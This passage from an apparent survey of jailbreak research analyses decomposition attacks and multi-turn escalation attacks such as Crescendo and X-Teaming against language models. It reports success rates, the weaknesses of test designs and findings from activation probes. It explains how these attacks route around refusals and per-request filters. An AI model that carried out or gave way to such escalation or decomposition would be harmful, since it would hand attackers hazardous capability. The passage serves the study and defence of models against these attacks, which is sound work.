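| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.7% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 65.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
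| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 84.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

Decomposition outperformed jailbreaks most clearly on GPT-5, which was also the model most resistant to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and the best jailbreak roughly matched the improved decomposition on the two Claude models. Gemini and o3-mini also answered most of the questions when asked directly, so the condition that the strong model refuses hardly held for them. The results fit the idea that training against jailbreaks protects less against decomposition, but a large gap on one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

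The 49-point difference in GPT-5's row overstates the uplift, because the 1.3% comes from refusals, which count as wrong answers. Guessing would score about 25%, and Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it filled all three roles and answered its own subquestions. Against those baselines, GPT-5 gave an uplift of about 12 to 26 points, depending on the baseline and the form of decomposition.

GPT-5 also refused about half of the subquestions, answering 48.3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. These models evidently did not classify many of the subquestions as harmless, so the attack achieved its results with only partial information.

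In a control using WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers willingly, the result reversed, and decomposition scored lower than asking directly. Splitting up a question apparently makes the answer worse, and the attack helps only when the model would otherwise refuse. The control also rules out the explanation that decomposition works just by giving a model more time to reason.

### What fifty multiple-choice questions can show

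Brown and colleagues report margins of about two points, which are too narrow to account for chance in which questions were included. With only 50 questions, that chance alone could shift a score near 50% by up to 14 points either way. The gap between 13% and 45% on GPT-5 is much too big to explain this way, particularly since both attacks faced the same questions, but the gap between 45% and 51% could be due to chance. A smaller set of 15 computer security questions showed a more modest uplift, partly because models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly.

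Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, so the answer key includes any mistake all three shared.

Multiple choice makes an attacker's task easier in one respect, because the options show what the answer might look like, which a real attacker would not see. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what models are useful for, such as hours of programming or fixing a plan that has gone wrong. A score on these questions measures whether knowledge gets past a refusal, but an attacker who obtains that knowledge is still far from completing an attack.

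The comparison with jailbreaks also depends on the budget. Twelve calls is a low limit for methods that work by trying many variations, and two of these methods used a 7-billion-parameter model to write their prompts. An attacker with more calls or a stronger model might have narrowed the gap on GPT-5.

### Screening the parts one at a time

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a guard model could pick out the subquestions. They gave Llama Guard 3 a mix of prompts, some derived from their refused questions and others from WMDP questions that models answer. To succeed, the guard model had to score the prompts derived from refused questions as more dangerous.

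| Prompts | AUC before training on the attacks | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Decomposed questions | 0.60 | 0.76 |

An AUC of 0.60 is not much better than guessing. Training the guard model raised its AUC to 0.76, but it still ranked the wrong prompt higher in about a quarter of pairs. Those conditions were favourable, since it had trained on prompts that the same weak model had written for the same test.

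The harmless prompts in this test came from specialist questions about hazardous biology, so they were much harder to separate from an attack than ordinary traffic would be. A filter could no doubt distinguish most subquestions from everyday requests, but a provider that wants to keep biologists as customers also has to distinguish them from legitimate specialist questions.

The guard model presumably did better than chance because some of Qwen's subquestions still contained traces of the refused question, which is consistent with GPT-5 refusing half of them. Because screening prompts one at a time worked so poorly, Brown and colleagues built a defence that keeps a record for each user. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark for agents that carry out the subtasks.

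### Replications with the models of 2026

Newer tests use stronger models both to work on the task and to answer the queries. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used open-weight models with their refusals removed, which could consult GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker model worked on the whole task, identified the steps it couldn't complete, and requested help with only those steps, using a new session for each request.

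The researchers used tasks from CyBench, a set of security puzzles with checkable answers, and BountyBench, in which the model must exploit a flaw in real software. Software graded both, so the results don't depend on the reliability of a model judge. Each weak model first tried every task up to three times without help. The researchers then counted how many of its failed tasks it could solve with help, considering only tasks that the strong model could solve but refused under a policy they had added.

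| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The attack still works, but its success depends heavily on the weak model. On one BountyBench task, Gemma-4-31B succeeded after three consultations. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which is about the same size, consulted Opus 18 to 27 times in each of three attempts and failed every time. It repeatedly queried Opus about files that only the weak model could open, and returned to questions it had already settled.

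The design probably makes the uplift look larger than it was, because the refusals came from the added policy rather than from the companies' own safeguards. With only those safeguards in place, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly, so a real attacker could have skipped the decomposition. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge that the policy is a measuring instrument, and they applied it to the consultations as well.

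The weak model also got extra attempts when it had help, but not when it worked alone. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each try. It will fail three times in a row about half the time, and if it then gets three more tries, it will succeed about half the time even without help. Some of the repaired failures may therefore be luck. Luck is unlikely to account for 8 out of 14, but it matters more for results like 2 out of 21.

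A separate biology test relied partly on real safeguards, because GPT-5.5 blocked nearly all direct requests. The test covered eight steps of a hypothetical attack, and Grok-4.3 graded the answers out of 100 using an expert's criteria. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software but no strong model, and 83.1 with both the software and GPT-5.5. About 13 points of the 21-point improvement therefore came from instructions and information about the grading, and about 8 came from GPT-5.5.

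The strong model helped most on steps that drew on ordinary laboratory knowledge. On steps where the requests themselves revealed a harmful purpose, GPT-5.5's classifiers blocked more of them, and the strong model added little or nothing. Per-request screening therefore provided some protection, even though the attack was meant to defeat it.

These scores depend on a grader that may miss serious mistakes. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted errors in chemistry answers and found that a grading scheme based on technical keywords caught only 10.5% of them, while their own method, which compares answers step by step, caught 50.9%. The biology criteria were more careful than a list of keywords, but a plausible answer with one fatal error could still score well.

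### Stronger answers and partial refusals

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, isolated the effect of the model that answers the questions. They used the same weak model to split each of 600 harmful aims into questions and combine the answers, and changed only the answering model. Four language models then compared the final results in pairs and chose the one that would help an attacker more. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger answering models tended to produce more useful results. This supports the part of Jones and colleagues' scaling claim for which their own data were weak. Because the study only ranks the answering models against one another, it doesn't show how much any of them adds to what the weak model could do alone.

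The models answered about 90% of the subquestions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused outright only 1.8% of the time. It partly refused 19.2% of the time, more than any other model tested, but still ranked among the more useful models to an attacker. A partial refusal often withholds the part that looks dangerous and supplies the rest, which may be all the attacker asked for. DeepSeek's model refused outright 11.1% of the time and ranked as less useful, perhaps because an outright refusal gives the attacker nothing to combine.

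Liao and colleagues also offer a theorem about why scale should matter. Let *R* be the chance that a model's answers to *k* questions combine into something forbidden, and *R*\* the same chance if the answers came from an ideal model that had learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. If the questions come from the same distribution, then

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

where Δ, the excess loss, measures how far the model's answers are from the ideal ones on average. As models improve, Δ shrinks and *R* has to approach *R*\*. With five questions and Δ at 0.01, the two can differ by at most 0.16.

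The experiment is better evidence for the trend than the theorem. Under the theorem, *R* can fall towards *R*\* as well as rise, and Liao and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove that risk grows with scale. The theorem is also uninformative for answers of ordinary length, because Δ adds up over the whole answer. For example, an excess of 0.05 per token over 300 tokens gives a Δ of 15, and with five questions the right-hand side is then about 6. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 6 rules nothing out.

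*Magnet* (2026) describes a test in which nine models received the same subtasks in one prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. Separate sessions produced an average success rate of 37.4% over all attempts, and fewer of the failures were refusals. But for some models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference. The test covered only two scenarios, so the average is weak evidence about harmful tasks in general.

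Test design has improved since 2024. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 91 tasks that the weak model can't complete and the strong model refuses when given the whole task. It adds a requirement that each part pass a check by itself. Every task comes with a program that tests whether the combined result works.

### What better open-weight models change

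A set of questions chosen to be too hard for a weak model soon becomes outdated. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger version of the weak model in the study by Brown and colleagues, answered 68% of their questions without help, while the 7-billion-parameter version reached only 50.6% with GPT-5 and the improved attack. An attacker with the hardware to run the larger model would have done better using it alone.

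The larger model could still benefit from GPT-5, but not as much. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open-weight models that were near the frontier at the time.

| Weak model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | about 26 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points |

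Kimi K2 scored 83% with help from Gemini 2.5, an uplift of 33 points, which implies a score of about 50% alone. The two largest uplifts are partly due to Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B refusing some of the questions themselves. An attacker who removed those refusals would start from a higher score and gain less from GPT-5.

A better weak model leaves fewer tasks for a strong model to help with, but it can solve a larger share of them with that help. In the CyBench test by Russinovich and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B left 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 might have helped with and solved 2 of them, whereas Gemma-4-31B left only 14 and solved 8. Total uplift therefore rose between these two models, even though fewer tasks remained. The zero uplift for Qwen3-235B suggests that this trend can reverse once the weak model nearly matches the strong one.

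Uplift can fall because the attacker no longer needs the strong model. In that case, the total danger has risen and the strong model's safeguards now do little to reduce it. If strong models regain their advantage on some kind of task, the uplift for that task will return.

Strong models can also make weak ones more capable through training. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on a strong model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on chemical weapons tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B, this closed about 39% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. Answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of the same gap. Training on textbooks, or on answers from the weak model itself, improved performance little or reduced it. Unlike a decomposition attack, this method needs the strong model only to produce the training data, so the provider has no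 requests to monitor after that.

### The case against testing models only in isolation

Developers normally test each model for dangerous abilities on its own before releasing it. Jones and colleagues argue that this misses the risk from combining models. In their experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B would each have passed such a test, Opus because it refused and Llama because it was incapable, but together they succeeded in 43% of cases. Better refusal training for Opus would not have helped, since the attacker never asked it for anything harmful in the combined attack.

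The result of a combined test also goes out of date when another developer releases a model. An unchanged strong model that adds nothing to today's weak models may add a lot to next year's. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use.

A developer cannot test every combination of models and does not need to, because it can look for the best partner, as a determined attacker would. The best partner is hard to predict. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, but help from GPT-5.5 enabled Gemma to solve three more and did not enable Qwen to solve any more. A developer would therefore need to try several weak models and give each a competent set of supporting tools.

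A harder objection is that a standard of zero uplift, meaning no added help to an attacker, would rule out almost any useful model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that only explained things clearly could help an attacker, for example by summarising server logs for a weaker model. They suggest weighing the uplift against the benefits. This is sensible, but it replaces a pass-or-fail test with a judgement, and developers have a commercial interest in judging their own models generously.

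Russinovich and colleagues propose, more modestly, that developers report resistance to decomposition separately from resistance to jailbreaks. For example, a developer who tested GPT-5 only with Crescendo would report an attack success rate of 13%, but the same weak model could reach 45% by asking GPT-5 about the parts of the task.

Such a report would also need a realistic baseline. Like the leakage measure, the uplift that Brown and colleagues report does not account for what an attacker could find with a search engine, although they say that web searches and open-weight models are enough to solve most of the tasks in older safety tests. Giving the weak model web access before measuring what the strong model adds would probably lower the uplift, and it would come closer to measuring what a provider could prevent by refusing.

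## Gradual escalation within one conversation

Escalation needs one continuous conversation because each message builds on what the model has already written, whereas an attacker who splits up a task can ask each question in a new session.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known escalation attack, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The user opens with a general question about the subject, which the model has no reason to refuse, and then asks in each message for a little more than the last reply contained. The user refers back to the model's own words instead of stating the goal, so the explicit material comes from the model.

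Suppose a bookshop has told its chatbot never to reveal how a detective novel ends. When one customer asks for the murderer's name, the chatbot refuses. A second customer asks what critics admire about the book, and the chatbot mentions the author's clever use of a minor character. The customer asks to hear more about that, and the chatbot lists some scenes. The customer then asks about the last scene, and the chatbot gives away the ending, even though the customer has never typed the character's name or the word "murderer".

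In a Crescendo attack, the user can let the model name the next step in the escalation. A message like "tell me more about the last one" is an ordinary request whose meaning depends on the previous reply, so a filter that checked only the user's messages would find nothing wrong.

Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern well but doesn't establish that models comply for the same reason people do. The researchers did find that skipping an early turn made later requests much more likely to fail.

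### The tests of 2024

The researchers first tried Crescendo by hand on seven models. They used ten tasks, ranging from a rant full of swearing to instructions for making an illegal drug, and allowed themselves up to four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task.

In two of those 69 cases, both on Google's Gemini service, an output filter flagged the result after the model had written it. The researchers confirmed this by repeating the test through the Gemini API without the filter. The filter did not flag the other eight successes on Gemini, but several were misleading opinion articles, which are hard for any filter to tell apart from legitimate writing.

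An automated version of Crescendo has GPT-4 write each message in response to the model's last reply, and it adapts when the model refuses. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 50 tasks from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, with up to ten rounds per run. They compared it with four other attacks:

- PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single prompt
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers
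- the Contextual Interaction Attack, which writes all its preliminary questions in advance
- Chain of Attack, another multi-turn method

The table gives the average success rate over all runs and the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded at least once.

| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
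| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

These results are dated, since the models are now obsolete and Russinovich and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack three months before publishing. One company worked with the researchers to improve its filters. The researchers presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

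The abstract puts Crescendo's lead over other attacks on GPT-4 at 29–61%, which is the gap divided by Crescendo's own success rate. In percentage points, the lead is 16 to 34. Two of the comparisons may also overstate Crescendo's advantage. The researchers had no code for many-shot jailbreaking, so they rebuilt it with different and fewer examples. They didn't repeat Chain of Attack ten times because it already makes parallel attempts by default, so its two figures are the same.

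If PAIR's average success rate of 40% had applied equally to every task, ten runs would have produced at least one success on about 99% of tasks. The actual figure was 76%, so PAIR failed in every run on about a quarter of the tasks. Crescendo failed in every run on only one task. In a second test, on 100 tasks from another collection, HarmBench, Crescendo had an average success rate of 63.2% on GPT-4 and succeeded at least once on 91% of tasks, compared with 38.9% and 70% for many-shot jailbreaking.

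Some successes involved no escalation. In a further test of 15 tasks on five models, the quickest success came on the first turn in 13 of the 75 task-model combinations. Many of those tasks involved political or health misinformation, which the models evidently did little to resist.

The researchers also took conversations that had worked on one model and replayed the user's messages to another. The replayed messages succeeded at least 90% of the time on one task and almost never on others. Some of them referred to replies that the second model had not given. A fixed list of conversations will therefore understate what an attacker who responds to the model can achieve, which makes escalation hard to test for.

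### Who judged the results

GPT-4 wrote the attacks and judged whether they worked. Sometimes the judge found that a response did the task, but marked it as a failure because such a response would break safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to review the first one's reasoning and reverse these decisions. The second judge also made mistakes, though the researchers describe them as much rarer.

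The researchers read the highest-scoring responses themselves to weed out false successes. This check supports the 98% of tasks with at least one success better than it supports the 56.2% average success rate, because one genuine response is enough to show that an attack can succeed on a task, while the average depends on the judges being right about all 500 runs. The researchers also used two commercial moderation services as a check, but neither had a category for misinformation.

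### People against defences tested on single turns

Crescendo targeted ordinary commercial and open-weight models. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead tested four defences designed to withstand jailbreaks. All four were modified versions of Llama 3 8B that developers had tested mainly against automated single-message attacks.

Li and colleagues hired experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each had 30 minutes to get a harmful response on one of 240 HarmBench tasks, in a normal chat window with no limit on turns. Up to three people could try the same task. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a task as broken if any of them succeeded.

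| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 70.4% |

RR and CYGNET interfere with the model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model while disturbing its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. CYGNET is proprietary, so its score of zero comes from its developers' own tests, which may have used different settings.

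CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks, but human attackers broke it more often. A developer choosing between the two using single-turn tests would have picked the one that was weaker against people. This reversal is stronger evidence against relying on such tests than the size of any one gap, because a test can underestimate attack success rates and still rank defences correctly.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of multiple turns. It compares people holding conversations with software sending single messages, and a skilled person might also write better single messages than the software does. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, but nobody tested how the same people would have done with only one. Li and colleagues suggest that test as future work and warn against treating their table as a direct comparison.

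Only some of the attacks were gradual. The red teamers labelled each success with its main tactic, and only one label described a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request. Other labels covered disguised wording, fictional settings and direct requests, and direct requests worked on all four defences.

The human success rates are probably conservative. After a human reviewer approved a success, GPT-4o also had to confirm it, and it rejected 6% to 12% of those it checked. A real attacker could also spend more than half an hour on a single goal. However, Li and colleagues tested the defended models without a guard model or other filter, which might have stopped some of the attacks in a deployed service.

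In a smaller test, the red teamers tried to recover biology knowledge that researchers had trained a model to forget. They had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total. Their success rate on 43 questions was about 26 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, even though they had no technical background in biosecurity.

The defences also made the models less useful to honest users. RR made the model produce gibberish in response to certain words, and one red teamer reported that even a question about what doctors do could trigger this. Another thought all the defended models were too cautious to be worth using.

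Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 user messages, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successes, but they removed many that dealt with biology, chemistry or computer security. They also removed all the models' replies, which was a sensible precaution but limits what a detector can learn from the data, because the meaning of a message in an escalation attack often depends on the reply before it.

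### Automated attacks that try many conversations

Paying people to attack models is expensive, so other researchers tried to automate the variety of human attacks. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorBreaker, which approaches a forbidden subject through people, books or events connected with it. If one starting point fails, the attack can switch to another. With up to three conversations of five messages per task, its success rate averaged 77.7% across six models, compared with 49.3% for Crescendo. The difference was largest on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, where ActorBreaker succeeded on 60% of tasks and Crescendo on 14%.

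*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of an attack among several models. One plans a range of conversations, another conducts them, and a third scores every reply so that the attack can adapt. The attack succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench tasks against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3.

The study's best-known result is a 96.2% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reputation for resisting single-turn attacks. Rahman and colleagues allowed 50 plans per task and ten turns per conversation for the Claude models, compared with ten plans and seven turns in the standard settings. They counted a task as a success if any of the plans worked. On one version of Llama 3, increasing the number of plans from ten to forty raised the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%.

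That version of Llama 3 had received extra training on multi-turn attacks generated with ActorBreaker. The training cut ActorBreaker's success rate from 79.0% to 21.4%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. The model had apparently learned to recognise one style of attack without becoming more resistant in general.

The successful conversations averaged about four turns and used between roughly 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, a small fraction of most of the models' context windows. The failures therefore were not caused by the models losing track of early messages in a very long context.

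GPT-4o guided the X-Teaming attack and also judged whether it had succeeded. An attack that keeps trying until the judge reports success will sometimes end with a response that the judge wrongly counted as harmful. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time and those of the guard model Llama Guard 3 only 69.1% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two attacks' success rates is therefore weak evidence that one works better.

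Other methods also gain from broad search. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports success rates of 97% to 100% on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for TEMPEST, which explores a branching tree of possible conversations. When the model refuses in one conversation, the attack software starts or resumes another. These rates measure how well a model withstands a whole campaign, so comparing them with Crescendo's 56.2%, an average over single runs, is misleading.

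### The same attacks under the same conditions

Published success rates for the same attack on the same model can vary widely. On HarmBench tasks, Ren and colleagues reported a 62% success rate for Crescendo against GPT-4o, while Rahman and colleagues reported 46%. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported 74% in *MT-JailBench*.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the apparent progress in attacks came from such differences in testing. They first ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench tasks, using roughly the budget and the judge that each attack's inventors had used. They then limited every attack to a total of ten exchanges with the model, including retries, and did not allow restarts after a failure. Separately, they required three judges to agree that an attack had worked. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. Foot-in-the-Door is another multi-turn method based on small steps.

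| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, one of the oldest of the five, rises from fourth place to first. It also came first on two versions of Llama 3, while X-Teaming did better on GPT-5, with 25.2% to Crescendo's 18.3%. The gaps between those two attacks could be due to chance, which with 159 tasks can shift a rate near 60% by 7 or 8 points either way. ActorBreaker's fall from 64.8% to 19.5% and Foot-in-the-Door's 69-point drop when other judges also scored the results are too large to be chance.

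The three-judge rule probably undercounts successes, because one mistaken judge is enough to discard a real one. It is still the better basis for comparing attacks, since it treats them all alike. Results from the larger budget better reflect a provider's actual exposure, because real attackers have no reason to stop after ten exchanges.

The two leading attacks write each message after receiving the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the difference. If so, Crescendo's reliance on the model's own words matters more than the elaborate planning of later attacks.

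### Which newer models resist

Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 models, again controlling the budget, and used only the strictest of the three judges to decide whether an attack succeeded. They added a hybrid attack called CrescendoX, which writes messages as Crescendo does and handles setbacks as X-Teaming does. The next table gives the success rates for ten of the models.

| Model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
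|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% | 39.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4% | 96.2% | 99.4% |

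Because an attacker can choose the method, the highest figure in each row is the best measure of a model's resistance. By that measure, the two Claude models resisted best, at 21% and 31%, followed by GPT-5 at 39%. Gemini 3 Flash did about as badly as GPT-4o, even though it is more than a year newer. The results for commercial models may also reflect the company's filters, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the model itself refused.

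X-Teaming's success rate was 3.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 96.2% that Rahman and colleagues reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later model was probably a good deal more resistant, but some of the difference comes from the attack's smaller budget. The ten-exchange limit lowered X-Teaming's success rate by 16 to 31 points on the four models where Zhang and colleagues measured its effect, and Rahman and colleagues had given the attack even more room on Claude. Plain Crescendo still succeeded on Sonnet 4.5 ten times as often as X-Teaming did, so a developer that had tested only with the newer method would have missed most of the problem.

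Success also depends on the subject. Crescendo scored only 13% with GPT-5 on Brown and colleagues' biology questions. HarmBench covers a much wider range of subjects, including harassment and misinformation, so the harm from a successful attack also varies.

Single-turn tests can still greatly understate how vulnerable a model is. In a comparison by the technology company Cisco, single-turn attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% on GPT-5.4, so the two models looked almost equally safe. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time on Opus and 24.7% on GPT-5.4. These rates are low by the standards of 2024, but they are about five times the single-turn rate for Opus and nine times the rate for GPT-5.4.

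Developers' reports on their late-2026 models mostly compare each model with its predecessor. Based on its own and outside tests, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories".

Anthropic reports less change. In its September 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, although it gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 overall. It failed less often in new multi-turn tests about elections, but its answers on some harm-reduction subjects were longer and more detailed than the company wanted. So single-turn and multi-turn safety don't always change together between models, and neither improves automatically as models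 become more capable.

The way a company sets up a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Cisco found that the multi-turn attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower when the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, was on. Reasoning is not a complete defence, however, since CrescendoX succeeded on 81% of tasks against the same model with reasoning on. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. A customer who builds an app on the model without such instructions may therefore get less protection than Anthropic measured on its website.

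## Why earlier turns change what a model will do

At the end of an escalation attack, a model answers a request that it would have refused at the start. One explanation is that the earlier turns change how the model treats the request. Another is that a long conversation gives the attacker more attempts, and a model that usually refuses will sometimes comply. If context is responsible, a provider has to judge each request together with what came before it, whereas limiting the number of attempts could prevent many of these attacks if the cause is repetition.

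### A test in three steps

Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of context with a mild task, getting Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The user asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of "the f-word", and finally for a paragraph using "it". The researchers left out some of these steps and measured how likely the model was to accept the last request.

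| Requests, in order | Chance that the model accepts the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| The same three, but with "the f-word" in place of "it" | under 1% |

The opening question still had a large effect two turns later. Without it, the model would probably have refused to write the paragraph, even though it had just written a history of the word.

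Russinovich and colleagues conclude from the last row that an attacker benefits from referring to the model's own output instead of naming the task. But the user had already typed "the f-word" one message earlier, so the context contained the term either way. A simpler reading is that the model's refusals depended heavily on the wording of the newest message, so it behaved rather like a per-request filter even though it had the whole conversation in its context window.

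The researchers inferred these percentages from only the first word of the reply. Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot", and often began a helpful answer with "Sure", so they compared the probabilities the model gave those two words. A reply that starts with "Sure" can still be useless, so the measure shows the model's initial reaction better than the final result.

They used the same measure to find which part of the model's history of the word mattered. They supplied the history one sentence at a time, and the probability of "Sure" generally rose with each addition, but it stopped rising when a sentence contained a reminder that the word was controversial. The probability still climbed to 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the accumulated text rather than one sentence.

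This fits how language models are trained. They learn to produce text that suits what precedes it, and refusal training has to override that tendency. In a simpler test, the researchers put sentences before an unfinished line of dialogue, and the angrier the sentences were, the more likely the model was to continue the line with a swear word. All of this evidence comes from one old model and one harmless task, so it shows that context can have a very large effect but not that it usually does.

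### What changes inside the model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the effect in model activations. They studied Llama 3 8B and RR, the hardened version that human red teamers had broken on about half of their tasks. RR's developers had found that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2% of runs against RR, not much below the 64.2% against the original model.

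The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to distinguish replies to harmful requests from replies to harmless ones. All the training examples were single exchanges, and the probe classified more than 99% of new single exchanges correctly. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations and fed each final reply back through the model, varying only how many earlier turns came before it.

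The probe generally classified less of the reply as harmful as more turns were included. Adding just one earlier exchange usually caused the biggest drop. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same material raised the harmful share again. The same text therefore produced activations that looked more harmless when it followed the conversation that had led to it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted each conversation into a single user message. The probe's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. So the division into turns and the label that marks some of the text as the model's own seem to matter very little in themselves. Using a single message isn't a practical shortcut for an attacker, who would have to write the model's half of the conversation. When the researchers instead prevented the model from using its earlier replies, the harmful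 share rose in some conversations and hardly changed in others, where the user's messages probably accounted for most of the effect.

The sample is small, with only five conversations from one attack, and all five succeeded. Without failed attempts for comparison, nobody can tell whether the harmless-looking activations caused the model to comply. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe might be reacting to some other difference between long conversations and the single exchanges in its training data.

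In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran Crescendo, X-Teaming and the actor-based attack by Ren and colleagues on three small open-weight models, and compared the activations with those from harmless dialogues. The two sets of activations became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on, so the researchers conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model.

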